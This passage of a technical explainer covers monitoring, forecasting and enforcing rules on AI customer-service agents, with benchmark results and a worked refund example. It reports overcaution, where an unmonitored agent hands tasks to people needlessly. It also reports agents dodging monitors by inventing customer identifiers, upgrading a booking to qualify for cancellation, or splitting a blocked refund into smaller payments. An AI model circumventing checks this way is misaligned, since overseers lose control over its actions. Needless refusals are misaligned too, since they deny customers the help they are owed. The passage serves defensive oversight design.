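So ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. The 38.66-second warning isn't useful, because at that threshold the monitor also flagged every safe run. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs to compute a forecast. Wang and colleagues based their recommendation of the 30% threshold on the same safe runs, so new safe runs might produce some false alarms. REDriver, an earlier tool, gave no warning in three of the seven scenarios at its least strict setting. But Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't establish which tool predicts better.

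In the household tests, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, carried out tasks from a public safety benchmark. ProbGuard either halted the agent at an alarm or added a warning to its prompt. The last two columns follow from the first two:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs avoided | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
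| Halt below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Halting the agent at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the original task completions.

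The halting rows also show roughly how well the forecasts separated dangerous runs from harmless ones. Without a monitor, the two percentages add up to 100%, so each run apparently ended either unsafe or complete. At the 30% threshold, the monitor stopped 28% of the runs that would have become unsafe and 18% of those that would have succeeded, which is not much better than stopping runs at random. At 70%, the forecasts were more useful, but the monitor still stopped two thirds of the runs that would have succeeded.

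Warnings did much better than halting for the same number of completions. Some of that advantage may come from reminding the agent of the rule, regardless of the forecast. A test that gave the same reminder at random times would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes forecasts from any source, measures their errors on past traces, and uses those errors to correct new forecasts. Its guarantee holds for a finite number of traces and doesn't depend on the quality of the forecasts. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for numerical measurements with time limits. Such requirements have a margin, for example the number of metres by which an aircraft stays above its minimum altitude,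 and are met when the margin is positive.

R1 has no such number, but a 24-hour limit on answering complaints does. An answer after 15 hours leaves a margin of 9 hours. Suppose the company has a program that predicts the margin one hour after each complaint. It runs the program on 99 past conversations that played no part in building it, called the calibration set. For each one it computes the error, which is the predicted margin minus the actual margin, so a positive error means that the program was too optimistic. It sorts the errors and finds that the 95th smallest is 6 hours. The guarantee for a new conversation then follows in four steps:

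1. The new conversation has an error too, though nobody knows it yet. Together with the 99 old ones, that makes 100 errors.
2. If nothing distinguishes the new conversation from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100.
3. With a probability of 95%, its rank is therefore at most 95, which means that the error is no larger than 6 hours.
4. If so, the actual margin is at least the predicted margin minus 6 hours.

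If the program predicts a margin of 9 hours, the corrected margin is 3 hours and the monitor reports that the company should meet the deadline. If the program predicts 4 hours, the corrected margin is negative and the monitor raises an alarm.

With K calibration traces and a permitted failure rate δ, the correction is the p-th smallest error, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. Since p can't exceed K, the company needs at least 19 traces for a 95% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

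Step 2 relies on exchangeability, the condition that every order of the 100 conversations is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The condition fails if the provider has updated the model since the calibration, or if customers behave differently in December. It can also fail because the company acts on the forecasts. If staff hurry to the flagged conversations and leave other customers waiting, the new margins no longer resemble the old ones.

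This method needs only passive observation, and the predictor can even be a language model prompted to guess. The guarantee still holds if the predictor is poor, but the correction becomes so large that the monitor can rarely report a conversation as safe.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 flights to train the predictor and 5,680 to calibrate it. With a 95% target, the bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. They also tested the method on a simulated car, using two steering programs and two requirements. With 200 calibration runs per program, the bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs. A result of 92 is within the range expected by chance.

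The theorem covers one forecast at one fixed time. If the company makes a new 95% forecast after each of ten steps, the chance of at least one wrong bound can reach 50%. Allowing each forecast a failure rate of 0.5% keeps that chance to at most 5%, but requires at least 199 calibration traces.

A variant of the method bounds the prediction error at each future time step separately, which helps identify which part of a requirement is likely to fail. But it must divide the permitted failure rate among the time steps. For the aircraft, it divided 5% among 200 steps, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. Lindemann and colleagues did not try the variant on the car because they had only 200 calibration runs, which was too few.

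### Why coverage says little about one conversation

The 95% is an average over all conversations, so the rate can differ widely between groups of customers. Among 1,000 conversations, the corrected margin might hold in 895 of 900 with ordinary customers and only 55 of 100 with customers who have threatened to sue. That totals 950, which meets the 95% guarantee even though the margin fails in almost half of the conversations with customers who have threatened to sue.

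Another weakness of the guarantee is that it limits the monitor's false assurances to 5% of all conversations, not 5% of those it reports as safe. If the monitor reports only one conversation in ten as safe, up to half of those reports could be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are not conditioned on the observed part of the current trace.

The 95% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A company has only one set, which may give lower coverage than that. With 99 calibration conversations, the true coverage is typically about 2 percentage points above or below 95%.

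The company can calibrate separately for customers who threaten to sue, if it has enough of them. The guarantee then holds on average within that group, but it still doesn't give the probability that this particular customer will get an answer in time.

### Calibrating for a changed system

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, adapt the method to systems that have changed since calibration. They assume the assessor knows an upper limit on the size of the change. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. At a distance of 0.142, no event's probability has changed by more than 14.2 percentage points.

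This applies to the event that the prediction error stays within the correction. To be sure of 80% coverage after the change, the assessor therefore picks a correction that covers 80 + 14.2 = 94.2% of the old errors. With 2,000 calibration traces, the correction is the 1,885th smallest error instead of the 1,601st.

Zhao and colleagues tested these numbers on simulated aircraft altitudes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration flights and 3.5 feet to the test flights, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The adjusted method reached the 80% target, but the original method did not. They also improved the variant that bounds each future step. They divide each error by its usual size at that step and calibrate on the largest result, so they no longer have to split the failure rate among the steps. Two versions of this, one for the measurements and one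 for the separate conditions in the requirement, reached 80% even without the adjustment because they are more conservative.

The adjustment works only for small changes, because no finite correction is enough once the total variation distance reaches the permitted failure rate. For a 95% guarantee, the distance has to stay below 0.05, and a new version of the language model at a refund desk could easily cause a larger one.

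It is also hard to know the limit in advance. In a robot-arm study, Zhao and colleagues use runs from before and after the change to estimate the distance. A company that already has hundreds of conversations with the new model could calibrate on those instead. The adjustment is most useful in the first days after an update, when the company has to guess the distance based on earlier updates. Drift detection can show that something has changed only after enough new cases have come in.

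### Judging a predictor

A company choosing between predictors should first check their calibration, meaning whether violations happen as often as forecast. If a monitor forecasts a risk of about 10% in each of 500 conversations, roughly 50 of them should go on to violate R1 within the horizon. If only 15 do, the forecasts are too high. Wang and colleagues call ProbGuard's probabilities well calibrated, citing a left-turn scenario in which the collision risk rises from 47.15% to 56.78% when another vehicle has priority. The increase is plausible, but they do not compare the forecasts with how often the car crashed.

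Besides being well calibrated, a useful predictor has to give clearly higher forecasts before violations than at other times. If 1% of large refunds violate R1, a monitor that always forecasts 1% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which refunds are more likely to violate R1.

The company should run this check before anyone acts on the forecasts. Once a monitor halts the agent at every alarm, nobody can tell which alarms were false. For a few weeks, the monitor can record its forecasts while the agent works as usual. If real violations would do too much damage, the company can run the check in a test copy with simulated customers.

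Lead time is the interval between the first alarm and the violation, and it has to be longer than the response takes. If the agent pays two seconds after asking for approval, an alarm at step 3 comes too late for a supervisor but early enough for a program that can hold the payment. Leads at this desk may well be short, as they were in the AgentDojo recordings, where early alarms had a median lead of one tool call. The share of violations with enough warning for the planned response is a better measure than the average lead time, because a few long warnings can raise the average even when many others are too short to be useful.

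False alarms should be counted per conversation, because the monitor makes a new forecast at every step. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of paying without approval at each of 20 steps. Before each step, the monitor samples the next step five times and raises an alarm if any sample violates R1. About 39% of conversations would then trigger an alarm, although only 9.5% would contain a violation.

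This problem is worse when violations are rare, as it was for ordinary runtime monitors. In the retailer example, 10 of the 1,000 large refunds each day violate R1. A predictor that separated good from bad runs as well as ProbGuard did in the household tests at the 70% threshold would raise about 9 true alarms and 650 false ones a day. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing each day's alarms would take about 55 hours.

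## Intervening before a violation

The refund company can enforce R1 without forecasting. It places a program between the agent and the payment tool, and the program holds every refund over $500 until the supervisor's approval is on record. In the refund trace, this moves the $700 refund from step 4 to step 5, so the trace meets R1.

This intervening monitor is the three-state automaton for R1 with one change. When the agent attempts an unapproved refund in the Waiting state, the monitor queues the refund and stays in Waiting instead of moving to Broken. Because the monitor never reaches Broken, an agent that tries to pay early in every conversation breaks R1 no more often than one that never tries.

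The labels still have to be correct, and the agent must have no way to pay without going through the monitor. Li and colleagues assume that their monitor, VIGIL, receives every tool call, and note that it cannot observe computation inside an opaque script. If the refund agent could run scripts, one of them might contact the payment provider directly. The company can prevent this by giving the payment password to the monitor instead of the agent. The monitor also has to distinguish proposed calls from executed ones. Xiao and colleagues' monitor removes rejected calls from its trace. Otherwise, a refund that never happened would count as a violation.

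### When holding one action comes too late

R1 is easy to enforce because a violation is a single action, and holding that action is always safe. R2′, which requires an answer within five steps of a complaint, is harder because a monitor can't produce a missing answer by holding an action at the last moment.

Suppose an answer takes three steps: the agent drafts it, a colleague checks it, and the agent sends it. The complaint arrives at step 1, so the answer is due by step 6 and the agent has to draft it by step 4. If the agent spends step 4 looking up the order again, the company will miss the deadline, although the verdict on R2′ stays "undecided" until step 6. To prevent the violation, a monitor has to act at step 4.

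The colleague may also take longer than expected. If a check takes one step in 90% of cases and two steps in the rest, a draft at step 4 leaves a 10% risk of a late answer, which the agent can't reduce afterwards. A monitor therefore needs some way to predict violations that become unavoidable before they happen, or that depend on people and systems it doesn't control.

### What a monitor can enforce

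According to Li and colleagues, who build on his result, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to halt the system can enforce only safety requirements. The monitor must halt every run that would break the requirement, but it must not halt a run that could still comply. It can therefore halt only when every possible continuation would be a violation. A safety requirement is one whose violations all reach such a point. Violations of R2 never do, because a late answer still satisfies it.

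Halting can't enforce every safety requirement either. If the company must answer within 24 hours, halting the agent prevents the answer, and the deadline still passes.

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a more powerful monitor called the edit automaton. It reads the system's actions one at a time and can release an action, suppress it or insert others. The monitor for R1 is an edit automaton that suppresses the refund at step 4 and inserts it at step 5.

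Enforcement theory has two standards for such monitors, soundness and transparency. Soundness, which here applies to the released actions rather than the verdicts, means that every trace the monitor lets through meets the requirement. Transparency means that the monitor leaves compliant behaviour unchanged. A monitor that blocks all refunds is sound for R1, but it is not transparent because it also blocks compliant refunds. A monitor that changes nothing is transparent but lets violations through. Holding large refunds until they are approved meets both standards, because no large refund is released without approval and those already approved go straight through.

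Since an edit automaton can insert actions, it can also enforce some liveness requirements. When the agent tries to close a conversation that contains an unanswered complaint, the monitor could first send its own answer. But an automatic acknowledgement would satisfy the wording of R2 without serving its purpose. The monitor could instead suppress everything after the complaint until the agent has written an answer, and then release all the actions at once. This works in theory, where the agent's actions are a fixed sequence. But a real agent needs the order record before it can answer, and it never gets the record if the monitor suppresses the look-up.

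At the end of a session, Xiao and colleagues' monitor returns a list of unmet obligations and prompts the agent to fulfil them. If a rule requires a particular action at the next step, the monitor rejects every other action until the agent takes that one.

R3 concerns rates, so a monitor has no single action to hold. The monitor could overturn refusals in one group until the rates matched, but that would treat customers differently because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.

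### Shields

A shield is an enforcement program that allows every action except those that could lead to an unavoidable violation. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them in 2018 to systems that learn by trial and error. A developer can compute one by working backwards:

1. Mark every situation in which the requirement is already broken as unsafe.
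2. Mark a situation as unsafe if every available action could lead to an unsafe one.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. While the system runs, allow only actions that cannot lead to an unsafe situation.

Under R2′, an answer still unsent after step 6 is a violation. If every check takes one step, an unchecked draft after step 5 is unsafe, because checking and sending it takes two steps and only one remains. Having no draft after step 4 is also unsafe, because two steps are too few to draft, check and send an answer. The shield therefore allows any action at steps 2 and 3, but if the agent still has no draft at step 4, it allows only drafting. If a check may take two steps, the shield requires a draft by step 3. If the colleague may take any amount of time to check, no choice of actions is safe, so no shield exists.

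A shield of this kind is suitable for black-box systems because it allows for anything the agent might propose, and so doesn't need a model of the agent. It usually needs a model of the environment, because the second step of the calculation depends on how other people and systems might react. The R2′ calculation needed only one fact about the environment, the longest time a check can take. A requirement that depends on what customers write would need a model of customers, and any model small enough to compute with will leave out most of what they might do. The original shields of 2015 were computed from the requirement alone, which is enough when the requirement concerns only outputs that the shield can change. R1 comes close to this, because the monitor can keep holding the refund whatever the supervisor does.

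### The weaker definition for language models

Alamdari and colleagues require much less of an intervening monitor, only that its changes don't raise the predicted risk. A monitor can meet this requirement by blocking every refund, by changing nothing, or by reducing the predicted risk of an early refund from 60% to 59%. The requirement therefore guarantees neither soundness nor transparency. Because it compares *predicted* risks, a monitor with a bad predictor can also meet it while making violations more common.

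The weaker definition is useful because developers can apply it without a model of the environment and to requirements that nobody can enforce with certainty. But the general algorithm doesn't check even this condition each time. It estimates the risk from the history before the agent's next output. If the estimate reaches the threshold, it replaces that output and accepts the replacement without estimating the risk again. So if the substitute model also proposed a $700 refund, the algorithm would let it through. For R1, the company should keep the plain hold on the payment tool as a backup to any intervention of this kind.

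### Ways to intervene

At step 4 of the refund trace, the company could respond in several ways:

| Intervention | What happens to the $700 refund | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The payment tool rejects it and the agent gets a reason | The agent stops trying or finds another route |
| Ask a person | It waits until the supervisor decides | Delay, and the cost of staff |
| Resample | The agent proposes new actions from the same history | Every new proposal may be the same refund |
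| Remind | A sentence in the prompt repeats the rule, and the agent chooses again | The agent may ignore it |
| Substitute | Another model chooses the action | The other model may be worse at the task |
| Halt | The conversation ends | The complaint stays unanswered |

When a monitor blocks an action, the reason it gives matters because the agent uses it to decide what to do next. The monitor built by Xiao and colleagues returns the name of the rule, a short explanation and, where possible, an action that would fix the problem. For the refund, the message could be "Rejected: request the supervisor's approval first." Depending on the rule, the monitor can also redirect a call to a safer alternative or pass the case to a person.

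Resampling works well when the agent violates a rule only occasionally. If 30% of its proposals violate R1, the chance that five independent proposals all violate it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the history has led the agent to propose the refund 95% of the time, the chance is 77%.

A monitor based on progression can translate the leftover formula into a reminder, since that formula describes what the agent still has to do. After the complaint at step 1, the reminder would be "The customer still needs an answer", and after step 3, it would be "Do not refund more than $500 until the supervisor has approved it". Halting the agent is the most drastic option, and in ProbGuard's household tests it reduced task completion far more than a warning did.

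### An experiment with three interventions

Alamdari and colleagues tested resampling, reminders and substitution on agents in their three simulated environments, but replaced the temperature measurement with a task of mixing paints to a target colour. The agents' instructions repeated the rules at every step, so any improvement was in addition to the effect of ordinary prompting. The researchers chose models that could do the tasks but still broke the rules often enough for an effect to show.

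At each step, the predictor estimated the risk that the agent would break each rule within the next three steps. When the risk exceeded the threshold, one of the following happened:

- **Resampling:** the agent produced five outputs, and the program chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminder:** the program added the leftover formula to the prompt in ordinary language and told the model to double-check that it complied.
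- **Substitution:** a second copy of the same model chose the output, with instructions to keep the rules but no mention of the task.

Each method had 40 runs in each environment, and the researchers counted violations using perfect labels. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate compared with no intervention. The size of the reduction varied by model and environment.

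Requiring only one of three interventions to beat the baseline is a fairly easy test. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one would have a lower rate than the baseline in about three out of four combinations by chance, because the baseline and the three interventions would each be equally likely to have the lowest rate. Chance probably doesn't explain an improvement in every combination, but it could explain some of the improvements. A company that wants to use these methods should choose one using a first batch of conversations and measure its effect on a second.

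Task performance, measured by the agents' total reward on a scale from 0 to 1, also did not fall significantly. But with 40 runs per method, a moderate loss could go unnoticed. If rewards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, two averages must differ by about 0.13 before the difference is significant at the 5% level. It is still surprising that substitution did so little damage, since the substitute didn't know the task. Perhaps it took over for only a few steps at a time, and the original agent could then carry on.

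### Blocking with a plan

An agent blocked partway through a task may not find a way to continue. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". An automatic verifier checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the agent gets the error and tries again, up to eight times.

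During the task, a monitor checks each proposed call against the same rules and blocks any that would break them. The agent can then consult the plan for a permitted next step. The plan also helps with obligations that blocking can't enforce, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a write that lacks an earlier read, but it can't make the agent read the file later. Soteria checks that the plan contains the later read and checks again at the end of the task.

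He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three existing tools. In NeMo Guardrails, a language model judges every call. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to calls, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions before and during the task. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule:

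| Model | Airline: no guard | Airline: best of the three tools | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guard | Retail: best of the three tools | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |

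Three of the four models did better on the retail tasks with no guard than with any existing tool. With Soteria, all four improved and none broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks.

That perfect compliance shows only that the monitor blocked what its formulas prohibit, because the same formulas define what counts as a violation. If a rule were missing from the formulas, breaking it would not be counted as a violation. He and colleagues did go through the policies clause by clause, which took a few hours per set of tasks, and they corrected some formulas while auditing the results.

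The completion figures are more informative. GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% of the airline tasks with an unverified plan, 50% with a verified plan built from reusable parts, and 60% once the monitor was added. Gemini 3 Flash completed 32%, 38% and 62%, so adding the monitor produced the larger of the two gains for both models. He et al. didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the plan and how much the monitor contributes on its own.

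Most of the results also come from a single run per task. In a five-run repeat with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had three attempts at each plan in that test instead of eight, which probably lowered its score.

Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a violation is. Planning also costs money. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 13 cents with Soteria and 3 cents without a guard, because the agent wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. The file and document tasks needed only one plan each, and there Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent.

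### Other results on live agents

Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor in seven kinds of customer service, including banking, healthcare and online retail, with 40 tasks each. Some tasks were requests that the procedure permits, and the others were requests that it forbids. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests stopped | Median extra time per task |
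|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Formal monitor | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second language model stopped nearly all forbidden requests, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. Prompting worked less well when procedures were long. With ten or more rules, an agent that had the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of the permitted requests, compared with at least 77% under the formal monitor. With a weaker version of the model, prompting stopped 45% of forbidden requests, while the monitor still stopped 98%. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the monitor grew out of that company's software, so an independent repeat would be useful.

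*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a much worse outcome from enforcement on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, tested with two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks, but recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks. Blocking also made the conversations longer and more expensive.

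The tasks and models probably explain much of the difference. Stopping the agent is enough to handle a forbidden request in Xiao and colleagues' test, whereas a τ-bench agent has to correct itself and still finish the job over 15 to 30 turns. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication. Stronger models under ordinary guards safely completed well over 5% of He and colleagues' airline and retail tasks, which suggests that the finding doesn't hold generally. The refund company should measure safe completion with its own agent, because the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many customers got help.

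### Choosing the threshold

When a monitor acts on a predicted risk, the company has to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose a violation of R1 costs $700 and a needless hold costs $7 in staff time and customer goodwill. If the probability of a violation is p, letting the refund through costs 700p on average. Holding it costs 7(1 − p), because the hold is needless only if there would have been no violation. Holding is cheaper when

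700p > 7(1 − p), so p > 7/707 ≈ 1%.

If approvals are structured records, R1 needs no threshold, because the monitor can check whether an approval exists. A threshold is useful if supervisors approve refunds in free text. Suppose a labeller estimates a 97% chance that "OK, I suppose" is an approval. The risk of an unapproved refund is then 3%, which is high enough that the monitor should hold the payment and request confirmation from the supervisor.

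The calculation relies on well-calibrated forecasts. A company can check its choice by running the monitor over past refunds and adding up the costs. Take a retailer with 10,000 large refunds in ten days, 100 of them without a valid approval:

| Hold if the predicted risk exceeds | Violations missed | Needless holds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hold | 100 | 0 | $70,000 |
| 10% | 40 | 100 | $28,700 |
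| 1% | 15 | 1,000 | $17,500 |
| 0.2% | 5 | 4,000 | $31,500 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 9,900 | $69,300 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% catches 25 more violations and adds 900 needless holds, which is worth it at these prices. Lowering it further to 0.2% catches another 10 violations but adds 3,000 more needless holds. A predictor that samples five continuations couldn't apply the 1% threshold, since its lowest estimate above zero is 20%.

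Each intervention has its own risk threshold. If a reminder costs 2 cents and prevents half of the violations, it pays off when the risk is above about 0.006%, and a hold becomes cheaper than a reminder at about 2%. The retailer could therefore remind the agent when the risk is between these thresholds and hold the refund when it is higher.

A forecast should cover the same period that the intervention protects. If each of 20 steps carries a 0.9% risk, a monitor that evaluates each step separately never reaches the 1% threshold, even though the risk over all 20 steps is about 17%, an expected loss of $116. If a single $7 review would make the whole conversation safe, the monitor should compare that $7 with the expected loss over the whole conversation.

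Some violations, such as sending one customer's medical details to another, can't sensibly be given a dollar value. For these, the company should enforce the requirement without a threshold wherever it can, and accept some needless holds. Holds also burden customers, so a $7 estimate that covers only staff time is too low and will make the monitor hold too many refunds.

### Needless blocks

At the 1% threshold in the table, about 12 of every 13 held refunds are harmless. A supervisor who sees so many harmless refunds may start releasing them all without reading them, including the violations. The company can test for this by occasionally adding a fake refund that the supervisor should reject.

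Strict enforcement of a plan also blocks harmless actions. He et al. give the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel one booking and look up another. Soteria's strict mode allows only the steps in the agent's plan, so the monitor blocks the look-up even though no rule forbids it. The normal mode checks only the rules and allows the look-up. The strict mode gives up transparency for tighter control, which may be reasonable for a bank transfer but not for a chat about televisions.

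Agents can be too cautious even without a monitor. On the retail tasks, the unmonitored Claude Opus 4.6 made the requested change in only 57% of the cases that required one, and it handed 23 tasks to a person. In one case it identified the customer, the order and the product in 11 calls, then transferred the exchange to a human. The company should therefore compare a monitored agent with an unmonitored one before blaming the monitor for unfinished tasks.

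### Repeated retries

When a monitor blocks a proposed action and resamples, each new attempt is another chance for a labelling error, so the monitor becomes less reliable as the agent proposes violations more often. Suppose a labeller misses 5% of violations and never flags a harmless action, and the monitor resamples until the labeller accepts a proposal. If 10% of the agent's proposals are violations, only about 0.6% of the accepted ones are. If 95% are violations, the labeller accepts the 5% of proposals that are harmless and another 4.75% that are violations it misses, so nearly half of the accepted proposals break the rule.

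The company can limit the damage by allowing two retries and then passing the case to a person. It can also use one labeller to choose among proposals and another for the final check, though two language models may make the same mistakes.

### Partly completed actions

A refund often involves several actions. The agent might cancel the warranty, tell the customer the money is on its way, and then call the payment tool. If the monitor blocks the payment, the customer has neither a warranty nor a refund. Blocking a tool's result after the tool has run doesn't solve this because, as Xiao and colleagues note, it doesn't undo the tool's effects.

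It is safest to check everything before the first action and to leave irreversible actions until last. Soteria's verifier examines the whole planned sequence in advance, so it can make these checks first. But Soteria also aborts a task if a tool returns a result that contradicts the tool's description, which can happen halfway through. The company then needs a way to reverse the earlier actions, for example by reinstating the warranty, or a person to resolve the case.

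Failed connections cause a similar problem. If the payment tool doesn't respond, the monitor can't determine whether the customer has received the refund, and a retry may pay the customer twice. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment provider recognise and ignore the duplicate.

### Agents that change course

A blocked agent may look for another way to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, most unsafe completions came from agents that invented customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. Soteria has rules against some invented values of this kind. It tracks where each value comes from and, for example, allows a refund only if the amount derives from an earlier look-up of the booking.

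Other detours use real values and permitted actions. In one of He and colleagues' airline tasks, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. A monitor that checked only the ticket class would have allowed the cancellation. At the refund desk, an agent that can't pay $700 might pay $350 twice, which a running total for each order would reveal. A precise explanation of the block can make this more likely, because an agent told that "refunds over $500 need approval" can infer that a $499 refund doesn't. The message should name the action the agent ought to take, and the monitor should treat a smaller refund on the same order soon after a block as suspicious.

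The agent may also stop after being blocked. In Xiao and colleagues' healthcare tasks, the completion rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation, although it was free to. Tests on recorded runs can't reveal either reaction, because the recording contains only what the agent did when nothing blocked it. To see them, the company has to run the agent in a test copy with the monitor switched on and follow each conversation to its end.

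## Choosing and combining the modes

The refund company could run all four modes at once, but each takes work to set up and fails in its own way:

| Mode | Access needed | Visible evidence | When it acts | Strongest guarantee | Assumptions behind it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log auditor | Stored traces | Whole conversations, and many at once | After the events | Every definite verdict is correct | Complete log, correct labels | The log omits the violation |
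| Runtime monitor | Live inputs and outputs | The trace so far | Right after each output | Every definite verdict is correct; for rates, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm | Correct labels, all events in order; for rates, a test that allows for dependence between outputs | Rare violations get lost among false alarms |
| Predictive monitor | Stored and live traces; for sampling, also queries from any point in a conversation | The trace so far and estimated continuations | Before a violation | A stated share of forecasts is right on average | New conversations resemble those used for calibration | Forecasts go out of date when the agent changes |
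| Intervening monitor | Power to hold or change outputs | The trace so far and the proposed output | Before an output takes effect | No released trace breaks a safety requirement | Correct labels, no way around the monitor, always a safe action left | It blocks harmless actions and tasks stay unfinished |

If the provider replaces the language model overnight, a hold on payments still works because the hold depends only on the payment call and the approval record. Forecasts calibrated on the old model may be useless after the change. The company should therefore not rely on a forecast alone to protect against an expensive mistake.

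### Four questions in order

For each requirement, the company can choose a mode by answering four questions:

1. Can anyone undo the harm? If so, an alarm or an audit may be enough. If not, something has to stop the action before it takes effect.
2. Does the requirement concern one action or a rate? A program can hold an action, but a rate needs a statistical test over many conversations.
3. Can the assessor query or block? An assessor who can't block can only raise alarms, and one who can't restart the agent from a chosen point has to forecast from stored traces.
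4. How fast must the answer come? A monitor has to report early enough for someone to act. If nobody would act before the end of the quarter, an audit is cheaper and can be more thorough.

The order matters because fast detection can't replace the ability to block an action. A monitor that reports an irreversible payment within one second is still too late. If the harm is irreversible and nobody can block the action, none of the four modes is adequate, and the company shouldn't let the agent take such actions.

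For R1, the company should hold large refunds until a supervisor decides on them. The company controls the payment tool, a single action can violate the requirement, and a mistaken $700 may never be recovered. The quarter had 820 large refunds, about nine a day, so one supervisor can decide on all of them. An outside auditor checking the same requirement can't block anything, so it would compare the log with the payment provider's ledger.

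R2 needs both runtime monitoring and log auditing. Holding an output doesn't help when the answer is missing, but a late answer still repairs part of the harm. The company can therefore monitor a 24-hour deadline and set a second alarm at hour 20, which leaves four hours to reply. The auditor then checks R2 itself on closed cases, where the verdict is no longer "undecided", and reads a sample of the replies to see whether they are real answers.

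R3 concerns a rate, so the company should use a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results, such as the betting test with an alarm at $40 in each direction. The company also has to decide whether an undecided result counts as a pass or a fail. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. With 1,000 customers per group and refusal rates of 12% and 17%, the single-look interval for the gap was 1.9 to 8.1 points. This result passes if the rule presumes that the agent complies, but fails if the company has to prove compliance.

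New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify how to judge that, and Cen and Alur warn that auditors could reach very different results. Auditors may use test data only when the historical data are insufficient, and they may not infer a person's race or sex when it is missing from the data. Because the audits are yearly, a tool that begins to discriminate a week after one audit could continue for most of a year before the next.

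### When prediction is worth its cost

Prediction adds little to R1 if approvals are structured records, because a single look-up at the moment of payment shows whether the payment was approved, which hundreds of sampled continuations could only estimate.

For the deadline in R2, it depends on how long an answer takes. Suppose 160 of the quarter's 8,000 complaints would miss the deadline, a late answer costs the company $30 in goodwill, and rushing a case costs $5. A predictor could flag cases one hour after the complaint, or a plain timer could flag whatever is still open later:

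| Warning | Cases rushed | Late answers avoided if there is time | Saving minus rushing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer at hour 20 | 300 | 160 | $3,300 |
| Timer at hour 4 | 3,000 | 160 | –$10,200 |
| Predictor at hour 1 | 400 | 100 | $1,000 |

If staff can answer within four hours, the timer at hour 20 is better than the predictor and needs no calibration. If a technician needs 18 hours to inspect the television, that timer comes too late, and the predictor is the only option in the table that saves money. But the saving of $1,000 a quarter may not cover the work of keeping the predictor calibrated. A retailer with fifty times as many complaints could reasonably decide that the predictor is worth maintaining.

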